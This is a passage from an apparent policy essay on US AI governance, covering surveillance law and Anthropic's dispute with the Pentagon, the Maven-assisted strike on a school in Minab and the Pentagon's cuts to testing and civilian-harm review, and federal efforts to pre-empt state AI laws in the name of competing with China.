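Existing law offers some protection. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts the records that agencies may keep on how people exercise their First Amendment rights, with an exception for authorised law enforcement. A court might also decide that compiling so many records is a search that requires a warrant. But someone would first have to bring a case, and people rarely learn that they are in a secret database. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was certain to intercept their communications.

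An agency that said it needed the files to find Chinese spies would have to show that it could not find the spies by examining only people it had reason to suspect. It should have to show this to someone outside the agency.

Requiring that uses be lawful also restricts autonomous weapons less than it seems to. A Pentagon directive first issued in 2012 calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but a defense secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress. To that extent, a supplier that agrees to all lawful uses is agreeing to whatever rules the Pentagon later adopts.

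### What only a statute could settle

Anthropic's contract could restrict only Anthropic's model. Even if the full D.C. Circuit overturned the designation, the Pentagon could still run the analysis of that city on a competitor's model. The courts can stop officials from punishing a company, but neither of these cases was about what the government may do with data it buys. Any ruling on that question would probably come years after the surveillance began and cover only one programme.

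Congress could pass a law that covered every agency and every model. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to get, but the Senate did not pass it. A law written for AI would have to cover the analysis of data as well as its purchase, because agencies already hold a great deal of legally acquired information. It might require an agency to get a warrant before compiling a profile of an American from bulk data, except in emergencies. This would slow some counterintelligence work. Legislators can decide openly, on the public's behalf, how much delay to accept, but a company and an under secretary exchanging emails cannot.

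The same law could set out the duties of suppliers and the military to each other. A supplier could set limits before signing, but would have to disclose any task it had trained the model to refuse. It could not alter a delivered model without the customer's consent, and would have to continue the service for a fixed period if either side ended the contract. These rules would give commanders most of the certainty that Thayer wants. In return, Congress could restrict the supply-chain label to concealed interference, which would take a one-sentence amendment to the definition that Katsas and Henderson disagreed about. It could also require agencies to give an American company a hearing before applying the label to it, except in a real emergency.

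Someone would also have to check that agencies obeyed, using records of what those agencies had asked the models to do. Anthropic never had those records. A law could give an inspector or a congressional committee access to them, although Trump's dismissals of inspectors general show how much oversight depends on protecting the people who do it.

Congress might decide to authorise the surveillance instead. Courts could then decide whether the law was constitutional, and voters would know which representatives had supported it. Anthropic could still refuse to take part, but it could no longer argue that Congress had never considered the question.

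## Rapid military adoption: Maven and the strike on the Minab school

In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted the argument for speed as its official policy on military AI. Seven weeks later the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and on the first day American missiles destroyed a school in Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. Officials who took part in the Pentagon's investigation blame outdated intelligence, hurried planning, cuts to the staff who protect civilians, and too much trust in an AI system called Maven.

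### "Speed wins"

The Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy on 9 January. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth described military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He told commanders and senior officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but gave no estimate of either risk. Alignment usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend, so Hegseth was asking them to tolerate systems that sometimes behave in ways people didn't intend.

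Hegseth wanted the newest commercial models in military hands within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. He listed testing, evaluation and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with slow contracting and the security approvals software needs before it can run on military networks. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" could waive any requirement not set by statute. In a speech on 12 January, quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". The strategy also contained the "any lawful use" instruction that led to the dispute with Anthropic.

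Hegseth did not abolish testing, and some of the barriers probably deserved to go. He wanted offices to accept one another's security approvals, for example. But his rules favour haste. An official who refuses a request for data must justify it within seven days, while the strategy does not require anyone to justify waiving a test. The Pentagon tests each new model before deploying it, as Judge Lin noted in the Anthropic case, but the 30-day target limits how long those tests can take. Project leaders must report their deployment speed every month. The strategy also calls for measures of usage and "mission impact", but does not mention errors or civilian deaths.

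Hegseth had already cut two groups of officials who might have slowed the military down. In May 2025 he roughly halved the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing, from 94 people to about 45, saying this would remove duplicated work. Congress had created the office in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. He also dismantled most of the teams that work to prevent civilian harm. The Biden administration had built these up after a drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 killed ten civilians whom the military had misidentified. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's reporting, Hegseth cut several of the teams by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people in all. The team at Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East,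 went from ten people to one.

### From database to missile

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to identify objects in drone video. The current version, made by the data company Palantir, combines more than 150 kinds of data, and commanders use it to choose targets and direct forces. It belongs to what the military calls the "kill chain", the series of steps between finding a target and hitting it. For a fixed site like the one in Minab, the process is roughly this:

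1. Intelligence analysts record in a central database what the site is and who uses it.
2. Staff load the site into Maven with other potential targets.
3. With Maven's help, staff draw up a list of proposed targets and match them to the aims of the operation.
4. Imagery specialists, targeting officers and lawyers review the proposals, and commanders decide which to strike.
5. Launch crews fire the missiles.

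People therefore act both before and after Maven, and Maven did not launch anything at Minab. But a commander who approves a strike relies on the database and the earlier reviewers for information about the site. If they all describe a school as a naval base, the commander is unlikely to catch the mistake.

In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets. Before the attack on Iran, Maven let them do much of that work in several minutes. They could have used the saved time to check the targets, but officials told Bloomberg that the administration's demand for an overwhelming assault left less time to finalise them.

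### A thousand targets in a day

The campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Planners had chosen many of the targets beforehand, so this was the rate of strikes, not of decisions. The time available to review each target depended on the number of reviewers and when they started. The table shows the average time per target for 1,000 targets, assuming that one person reviews each target and reviewers work 12 hours a day.

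| Reviewers | If they have one day | If they have five days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 seconds | 3.6 minutes |
| 10 | 7 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 50 | 36 minutes | 3 hours |

Suppose a reviewer takes 30 minutes to do a basic check for civilians, which involves comparing old and new satellite images, searching for the site online and looking for signs that civilians use it. A thousand checks would take 500 hours. Working 12 hours a day, a team of ten, the size of Centcom's civilian-harm team before the cuts, could finish in a little over four days, while one person would need about six weeks.

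The real figures were certainly different. Analysts and lawyers also review targets, and a small team could skip a radar station in the desert and concentrate on buildings in towns. But the calculation gives an idea of how little work a check would have taken. According to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), the Pentagon has asked Congress for an extra $67 billion for the conflict, enough to pay for 500 hours of work many thousands of times over.

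### What happened at Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the base. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. In 2019 an American analyst recorded changes to the site, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and the site became one of the recommended targets for the first day of the war.

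Two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the school building and its grounds on Saturday 28 February, a school day in Iran. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not possess. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded the school building was the intended point of impact, so it was not hit by a missile that had missed the base next door.

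The death toll is less certain. Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children, and Iranian state media report 168. The American government has not confirmed any figure. In March the Iranian-American journalist Banafsheh Zand told Fox News that the numbers came only from the regime. She said the school served the children of Revolutionary Guard sailors and suggested that the regime had used it as a shield. Her caution about the numbers was reasonable so early in the war. But a parent's job does not make a child a lawful target, and an attacker must take feasible precautions even if the enemy puts civilians in danger.

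No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site, partly because so few were left and partly because commanders had decided not to involve the team in planning. Such reviews had become routine but were never compulsory. Bloomberg's sources could not say whether one would have prevented the strike, though a review that included a recent satellite image would have had a good chance of doing so.

### How much was the AI's fault?

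The original mistake was human and had nothing to do with AI. Militaries can hit the wrong building without Maven. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because intelligence officers had wrongly identified the building as a Yugoslav military office and their databases still listed the embassy at its old address.

Maven seems to have contributed to the strike because people trusted it to do something it did not do. Investigators told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why they expected this. Palantir says it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true, since the software may have worked as the contract required while its users believed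 it was checking their data.

Operational testing is partly meant to find misunderstandings like this by having ordinary users work with a system under realistic pressure, though it might have missed this one. Maven had been in use for years, and nobody has shown that the January strategy or the cuts to the testing office affected how Centcom used it. But the strategy and the cuts do make it harder to find other misunderstandings before they surface in a war.

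After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already found some. This supports the view that AI can make targeting safer, but the armed forces got this fairly obvious safeguard only after using the system to plan a thousand strikes.

Maven reportedly included Anthropic's Claude at the time of the strike. According to The Next Web, Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. He plausibly did not know, since Anthropic cannot see what the military asks its models to do. If a human did make the final decision, the two restrictions Anthropic was defending the week of the strike, on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare, would not have prohibited using Claude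 to help draw up the target list.

### The case for speed

Slow adoption can also kill people. On 1 March an Iranian drone that American defences had failed to detect hit a command post at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait and killed six Army reservists. The unit had asked for more protection against drones the week before but never received it, according to IBTimes UK's *Army Inquiry Recommends No Disciplinary Action Over US Soldiers' Deaths in Kuwait*. The Senate Appropriations Committee complains more generally, in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, that the military buys new technology too slowly and is slow to learn from modern battlefields. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, has likewise argued that the department has long used too little AI, according to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military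 Power*.

A fast opening attack can save lives too. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and had reason to fear the response. The Army's report on Port Shuaiba, which CBS News obtained and described in *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*, calls Iran's strikes on American bases the most intense sustained air attack on US forces since the Second World War. Any launcher destroyed on the first day could not be used in later strikes. Deterrence also depends on enemies believing that American forces can act quickly, so a reputation for adopting new weapons late would weaken it.

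These arguments are strongest for defences against an attack already under way. Warships have had automatic modes for shooting down missiles since the 1980s, because no crew could react in time to several at once. Haste is dangerous even there, as when American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft over Iraq in 2003. The soldiers at Port Shuaiba lacked equipment that somebody should have sent them, not equipment held up in testing.

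The case for speed is much weaker when the target is a building. The school had stood behind its own wall for nine years and could not move, and the United States had chosen the date of the attack. If planners had been short of time, they could have left the sites they had not checked off the first day's list and hit them later. The delay would have given some Revolutionary Guard units a chance to disperse, which is a real military disadvantage but a small one when spread over a thousand targets. Competition with China, the usual reason for rushing AI into service, did not require anyone to approve the Minab target that week either.

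### A contest of adoption

Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, disputes the idea of an AI arms race. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, recorded in October 2025, he pointed out that AI accounts for only about 1 per cent of the American defence budget. He sees an "adoption competition", in which armed forces gain more from working out how best to use the technology than from having it first or having the best version. Several armies had tanks between the world wars, for instance, but differed greatly in how well they used them.

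Hegseth would agree with part of this. His strategy calls for constant experiments by soldiers in the field and treats the rate of adoption as decisive. But if Scharre is right, adopting AI quickly is not enough to win. An army that installs every new model within 30 days will still use it badly if its staff do not know what the software checks. Testing and review help an army learn to use a system well, so an army that cuts them could lose the competition.

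Scharre also takes the pressure for speed seriously. He quotes Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, who asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made bad decisions but made them faster. Scharre fears that each side will remove people from decisions because the other might, as in high-frequency trading, until fighting escalates faster than anyone can stop it. Stock exchanges can suspend trading when prices fall too quickly, but a war has no equivalent. He expects this change to take decades, and at Minab people were still in the loop at every stage. The problem there was that they had too little time and trusted what they had been given too much.

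He gives an older example of the same weakness. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a computer system, VRYAN, to estimate the likelihood of an American surprise attack from signs such as the amount of blood held in blood banks. KGB officers earned credit for sending reports, so they sent many, and much of the data was worthless. Hegseth's monthly rankings of projects by speed and impact could create a similar incentive, since the people who supply the figures will want their projects to look fast and successful.

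### Who has answered for the strike?

The military's own investigation began well. Within a week, investigators thought American forces were probably responsible, Stewart and Ali reported in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, ordered a formal inquiry under a general from outside his command. Hegseth promised, in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026), "We'll get to the truth and we'll share it when we have it." President Trump, who had earlier suggested that Iran was to blame, said in July that he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what happened. By September, officials said the inquiry's report had been nearly complete for several months. In October, Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff they intended to withhold it until after the midterm elections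 at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. By late November, the Pentagon had not published it.

Earlier administrations did better. Eleven weeks after the Belgrade bombing, the director of the CIA publicly explained the mistake to a congressional committee, and the agency later dismissed one officer and reprimanded six. The Pentagon admitted within three weeks that its Kabul strike was an error, though it punished nobody. A report on Minab might reveal how Centcom uses Maven, and the Pentagon could reasonably black out those passages. But a democracy cannot accept an approaching election as a reason for secrecy. Voters chose a new Congress on 3 November without the government's account of what Bloomberg calls the American targeting error that has killed the most children this century.

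Some of this reluctance has little to do with AI or foreign victims. The Army took almost nine months to brief the families of the soldiers killed at Port Shuaiba, recommended no discipline and did not publish its report. But those families could at least question a general for three hours, and a wounded officer, Major Stephen Ramsbottom, could file a whistleblower complaint with Congress. Parents in Minab have no representative in Washington and depend on Americans to ask questions for them.

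In July Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand gave the administration a week to disclose its findings on the school strike, as Stewart and Ali reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). In October more than 70 Democratic lawmakers sent Hegseth questions about civilian deaths. Neither request produced the report. Hegseth had also ordered on 3 March that no congressional delegation get help visiting Centcom's region without his personal permission. In October the Pentagon kept two senators, a Democrat and a Republican, from visiting an air base in Qatar that Iran had hit, according to The Atlantic's account in Minval Politika's *Пентагон засекретил ущерб от иранских ударов даже для Конгресса*. Centcom says it has had about 60 briefings, calls and other contacts with Congress in a year.

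Legal action over the strike is unlikely to succeed. *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), published on 22 November by the Russian state outlet Sputnik and relaying Iranian state television, reported that Tehran had begun proceedings in the United States and four European countries. American judges usually refuse such cases. In 2010 the appeals court in Washington dismissed a suit by the owners of a Sudanese medicine factory that American missiles had destroyed in 1998, holding that courts could not second-guess a president's decision to attack it. European courts generally treat foreign states as immune for what their armed forces do in war. Neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction, but that might also expose Iranian officials to prosecution, since the same UN mission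 accused them of crimes against humanity.

That mission judged the strike most harshly. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, and said that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". Its report is not binding, and the State Department dismissed it, noting that the United States had left the UN Human Rights Council, which set up the mission.

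Journalists have therefore supplied most of what the public knows. Reuters disclosed the first assessment of American responsibility, and Bloomberg reported the 2019 analyst's ignored note and the investigators' criticisms. In July CNN reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. But the journalists' sources are mostly anonymous officials, who may prefer to blame software, budget cuts or a hurried White House rather than particular officers. Readers cannot check these officials' accounts without the report, and newspapers have no power to discipline anyone.

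Legislators may soon get further. The House committee's version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the report within 30 days of its completion, and the Senate's draft also seeks to force its release. But the Pentagon decides when its investigation is complete, and in October it still described it as ongoing. A fixed date in the House clause would solve this. The two chambers had not agreed on a final bill by mid-November. Democrats take control of both on 3 January 2027, and Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) expects Adam Smith and Jack Reed to chair the armed services committees. Whether or not the bill has passed, Democrats will then be able to subpoena the report and question Hegseth and Cooper under oath. They could also require a civilian-harm review by statute, which would put it outside the Barrier Removal Board's authority.

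## Competition with China as a reason to block state AI laws

American states enacted 145 AI laws in 2025, over 50 per cent more than the year before, according to Multistate.ai figures reported by S&P Global. Congress has passed hardly any. Since May 2025 President Trump and Republican leaders in Congress have tried to stop states from enforcing many of these laws, arguing that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies and help China. The Senate rejected the first attempt by 99 votes to 1, and Trump then pursued much the same aim by executive order. By early December 2026 Congress had not agreed to override the state laws, and the main bills on frontier AI would leave stricter state laws in place.

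### The ten-year moratorium

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214 (Hendrix and Lima-Strong, *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*, 2025). One clause would have stopped states and cities from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. It would have covered laws on the use of AI in hiring, housing and government benefits, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*, which quotes this wording. Ten years is a very long time in this field; OpenAI, for example, did not exist in May 2015. Before the vote, the drafters limited the clause to AI in interstate commerce and exempted laws with criminal penalties, IAPP reports. They proposed no federal rules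 to replace the state ones.

Brett Guthrie, who chaired the committee that wrote the clause, defended it, saying "We have to beat China", according to longform.social. Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that having "50 different states hyper-regulating AI" would have implications for national security, the Daily Caller News Foundation reports. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said in June that she had not known about the clause and would have voted no if she had. Her no vote alone would have defeated the bill. Any legislator could read the clause, unlike the 1944 funding for the atomic bomb, but it was a few lines in a very long bill about other things.

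Senate Republicans were using a procedure that lets budget bills pass by a simple majority but excludes provisions that are not mainly about the budget. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a funding condition: states would have to pause their AI laws to get additional money from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme (BEAD), which pays for internet connections in places that lack them. Cruz's side described this as an optional $500 million fund (Senate Commerce Committee, *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*). Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said it held the programme's entire $42 billion hostage (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*).

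Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project, a group aligned with the technology industry, argued for the moratorium, telling The Texas Tribune (2025) that the country was "in a race with China to lead the future of artificial intelligence". The Alliance for Secure AI, which opposed it, prepared advertisements reminding conservative viewers that Republicans, including Cruz, had themselves warned about AI going rogue. Seventeen Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states also opposed the moratorium, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version with exemptions, but the deal collapsed during an all-night session. On 1 July the Senate removed the provision, with only Thom Tillis voting to keep it.

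The 99 to 1 vote exaggerates the opposition, since even Cruz voted for removal once the deal had failed. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reports that the measure's powerful supporters included Microsoft, Meta and Trump's technology advisers. But the argument about competition with China did not persuade enough senators to accept a decade without state rules.

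### The executive order

Later that month, the White House published its AI Action Plan, in which it told federal agencies to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding AI-related funds. Tech Policy Press called this a soft moratorium. The White House promised to respect "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation", but left agencies to decide which laws those were. Republican leaders then tried to add pre-emption (federal law overriding state law) to the annual defence bill, but gave up in early December.

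On 11 December Trump signed an order that begins with the race. In the text published as the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that its companies needed freedom from "cumbersome regulation" to win. The order gave federal agencies several tasks:

1. The Justice Department creates a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
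2. The Commerce Department publishes a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days.
3. Commerce denies the states on that list any BEAD money not needed for building networks, as far as federal law allows. Other agencies consider similar conditions for their own grants.
4. The Federal Communications Commission considers a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission explains when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models alter "truthful outputs".
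5. Trump's advisers draft a bill for Congress.

Under the order, the advisers' draft bill must not override state laws on child safety, data centres or state governments' own use of AI. This limit applies only to the bill, so the task force may still sue over such laws.

The law firm Baker Botts explains that the order does not itself invalidate any state law. The task force still has to win in court. One of its suggested arguments is that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, but this became harder to argue in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the sale of pork even though most of the affected farmers were in other states.

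The funding condition is constitutionally awkward because the Senate had removed a similar one, attached to the same programme, five months earlier. When the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952, several justices gave weight to Congress having considered and rejected granting such a power. The parallel is imperfect because removing a clause from a bill does not make its opposite the law, and Trump told officials to stay within existing statutes. But according to Lawfare, the authority he cited consists of provisions on approving and using BEAD funds. Congress wrote those in 2021 to get people connected to the internet, and they are a weak basis for penalising states that regulate AI.

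The first big lawsuit concerned Colorado, whose law aims to prevent AI from discriminating in hiring and other important decisions. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026), the department argued that the law violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by requiring developers to discriminate. The law firm Jenner & Block reports that Colorado then agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court had ruled on a request to suspend it. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) notes that this was the only state law Trump had named in his order. The government may be right about equal protection, but a rule about job applications has little to do with whether America or China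 trains the strongest model, so competition with China does not explain why the government started with this law.

### What the states require

Three states have passed laws specifically about frontier models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that develop very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives companies of the same size 72 hours to report an incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers,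 starting in 2028.

California also requires these companies to send its emergency services office summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in models they use internally. The White House's testing scheme largely misses these risks. A company may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the documents it publishes, but it must, as far as it safely can, say what kind of information it removed and why. This is close to Thompson's rule about state secrets, applied to companies.

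The duties described here differ from state to state, but they do not conflict, because none requires something that another state prohibits. A company can meet both the New York and California deadlines, for example, by reporting every incident within 72 hours.

### The federal bills of 2026

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws it considered too burdensome. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said that fifty regulatory regimes would "jeopardize America's lead in the AI race" (WTOP, *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*, 2026). The law professor Saurabh Vishnubhakat expected such a federal statute to override parts of Texas's AI law, which had passed with support from both parties. Also in March, Senator Blackburn published a draft that would override state laws only where they conflicted with it (Mondaq, *Congress Takes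 Aim At AI*).

On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would bar states from regulating how companies build AI models, though states could still regulate how people use them. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft offered federal rules in return. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that large developers would have to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The federal rules and the freeze on state laws would expire together unless Congress renewed them.

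*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites lawyers who think the draft's federal duties draw on the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which the draft would have suspended. Consumer groups and the trade union federation AFL-CIO objected to the pre-emption clause, while two technology trade associations supported the draft. Ted Lieu, a Democrat who had led a House task force on AI with Obernolte, joined his fellow co-chairs of a House AI commission in saying that the draft could not be the basis for productive dialogue.

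The sponsors split the draft into eleven bills to get it through as many as eight committees. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By mid-September, none of the bills had reached the House floor. The rules for frontier models became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The version introduced in July would have let the commerce secretary restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, 2026, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*).

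After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan rewrote the bill so that it would override only state laws weaker than its own rules. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. By 4 December the bill had two rivals, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act, and none of the three would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

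None of them is close to becoming law. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so they will need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. If Trump vetoes a bill because it leaves state laws in place, they will need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to override him.

### One rule or fifty

Supporters of pre-emption often say that a patchwork of state laws hurts small firms most. The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, told the Senate committee that complying with a patchwork on a tiny budget was "a complete barrier to entry". A ten-person company that sells hiring software across the country, for example, may have to produce different notices, tests and records in each state, and the legal work costs about as much for ten customers as for ten thousand. But the main duties in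 the frontier laws apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The small-firm argument therefore supports a national rule on how businesses use AI much more than one on how developers build frontier models, yet the June draft would have left rules on business use to the states.

There are better reasons for a federal rule on frontier models. A model that can help someone attack a power grid is dangerous in every state, not just its developer's. State officials cannot see classified test results or negotiate with China. A national rule would also be more democratic in one respect. According to S&P Global, two Republican members of Congress, Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy, complained that the RAISE Act makes New York a "de facto national regulator". A developer is unlikely to train a separate model for New York, so people in Texas may have to live with rules made by legislators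 they cannot vote out.

That is a good argument for Congress to write a law, but the House moratorium would have removed the state rules without putting a federal law in their place. Guthrie insisted that Congress would not replace something with nothing. In the Senate committee's collection, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, defended the pause as putting "getting regulation right over getting it fast". Cantwell replied that a federal law was not "going to happen anytime soon", and seventeen months later Congress had still not passed one. In September 2026, while the leading developers were calling for a slowdown, Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation. Caution about writing laws and a preference for national ones are each reasonable, but together they leave the country without rules while companies build as fast as they can.

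The Republican governors accepted that AI was central to industrial competition with China, but they wrote that America "should not sacrifice the health and safety and prosperity of its people". They believed that states had found ways to curb the worst uses of AI while encouraging growth. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Shines a Light on the Ugly in Republicans' Big Beautiful Bill* quotes their letter, which Cantwell read out.

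It is also unclear how much state laws slow AI developers. None of the supporters' statements collected by the Senate committee includes an estimate of how many weeks a state law would delay a frontier developer. SB 53 was in force throughout 2026, while Anthropic and OpenAI, both based in California, released a series of stronger models and Chinese developers stayed behind. The American companies might have moved even faster without the law, but publishing a safety plan and reporting accidents takes little work compared with training a frontier model. Stricter laws might slow developers more, and an audit that delayed a release would be a better test of the argument.

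Cruz cites Europe as a warning about regulation. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, he notes that the American and EU economies were about the same size in 1993 and that the American one is now more than 50 per cent larger. He credits shale gas and oil as well as lighter regulation of the internet, so even on his account regulation explains only part of the gap. Differences in population growth, investment and exchange rates also matter. The European Union has since delayed some of its own AI rules, partly because it shares his worry that regulation holds back the economy.

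Congress has to decide the right balance between Washington and the states. Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute and welcomed the White House's proposals, agrees that Congress is "where preemption authority ultimately lies" (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands*, 2026). An executive order can direct federal lawyers and some federal money, but it cannot provide the public debate or the recorded vote that a statute requires.

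### Who talks about the race, and why

Researchers were already worried about this kind of argument in 2018, when Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of a race from the dangers of talking about one in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They argued that the language of a race could make governments less willing to cooperate or take precautions, and could help start a race that did not yet exist.

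The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, has collected examples of the companies and their allies citing competition with China to resist regulation. An Associated Press photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 hearing, which included the reply that breaking up Facebook "strengthens Chinese companies". In 2021 twelve former defence officials wrote to Congress that antitrust bills would endanger national security. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations linked to or funded by big technology companies. In 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce suggested that a federal privacy bill could make American companies less competitive with China. In 2025 the Chamber supported the moratorium, arguing that conflicting state and local rules would hurt small businesses most. The Chamber may have objected only to that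 particular privacy bill, but both positions meant delaying regulation.

AI Now also disputes the idea that Chinese companies face no rules. Although the Chinese government watches citizens closely, China has strict data protection laws for companies and has pursued Alibaba and Tencent for breaking competition law.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors have since traced how the technology industry used the race to promote its wider agenda, in a study that one of them summarises in Transformer. Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling Trump that America must win the "AI war". His company had received a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, says that either America or its adversaries will own AI. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen used China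 to argue against safety regulation, while Biden's officials and Dario Amodei used it to argue for export controls, which are themselves a demanding form of regulation. Trump continued to invoke the race, but to justify deregulation. Since the race can be used to support such different policies, it cannot settle the choice between them.

Such research can show who made an argument, when, and what they stood to gain, but not whether they believed it. The Transformer article acknowledges that some advocates are sincere. Even Zuckerberg's notes show only that he had prepared the argument, and he may also have thought it was true. Interests are common on the other side too. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder is Open Philanthropy, a foundation it lists among the influences on Biden's chip policy. An argument from an interested party can still be correct, so a legislator has to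 examine the evidence about China anyway.

One can learn more by checking whether people follow the argument when it is inconvenient. In the same month that Trump told the states they were endangering the race, his administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues, though none had yet shipped and Nvidia later halted H200 shipments to China. Supporters of such sales argue that they keep China dependent on American technology. But Chinese developers lack chips more than anything else, and one would expect a government that considered the race too close to allow a state law on hiring software to be much more careful about selling chips to China.

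### What the public has agreed to

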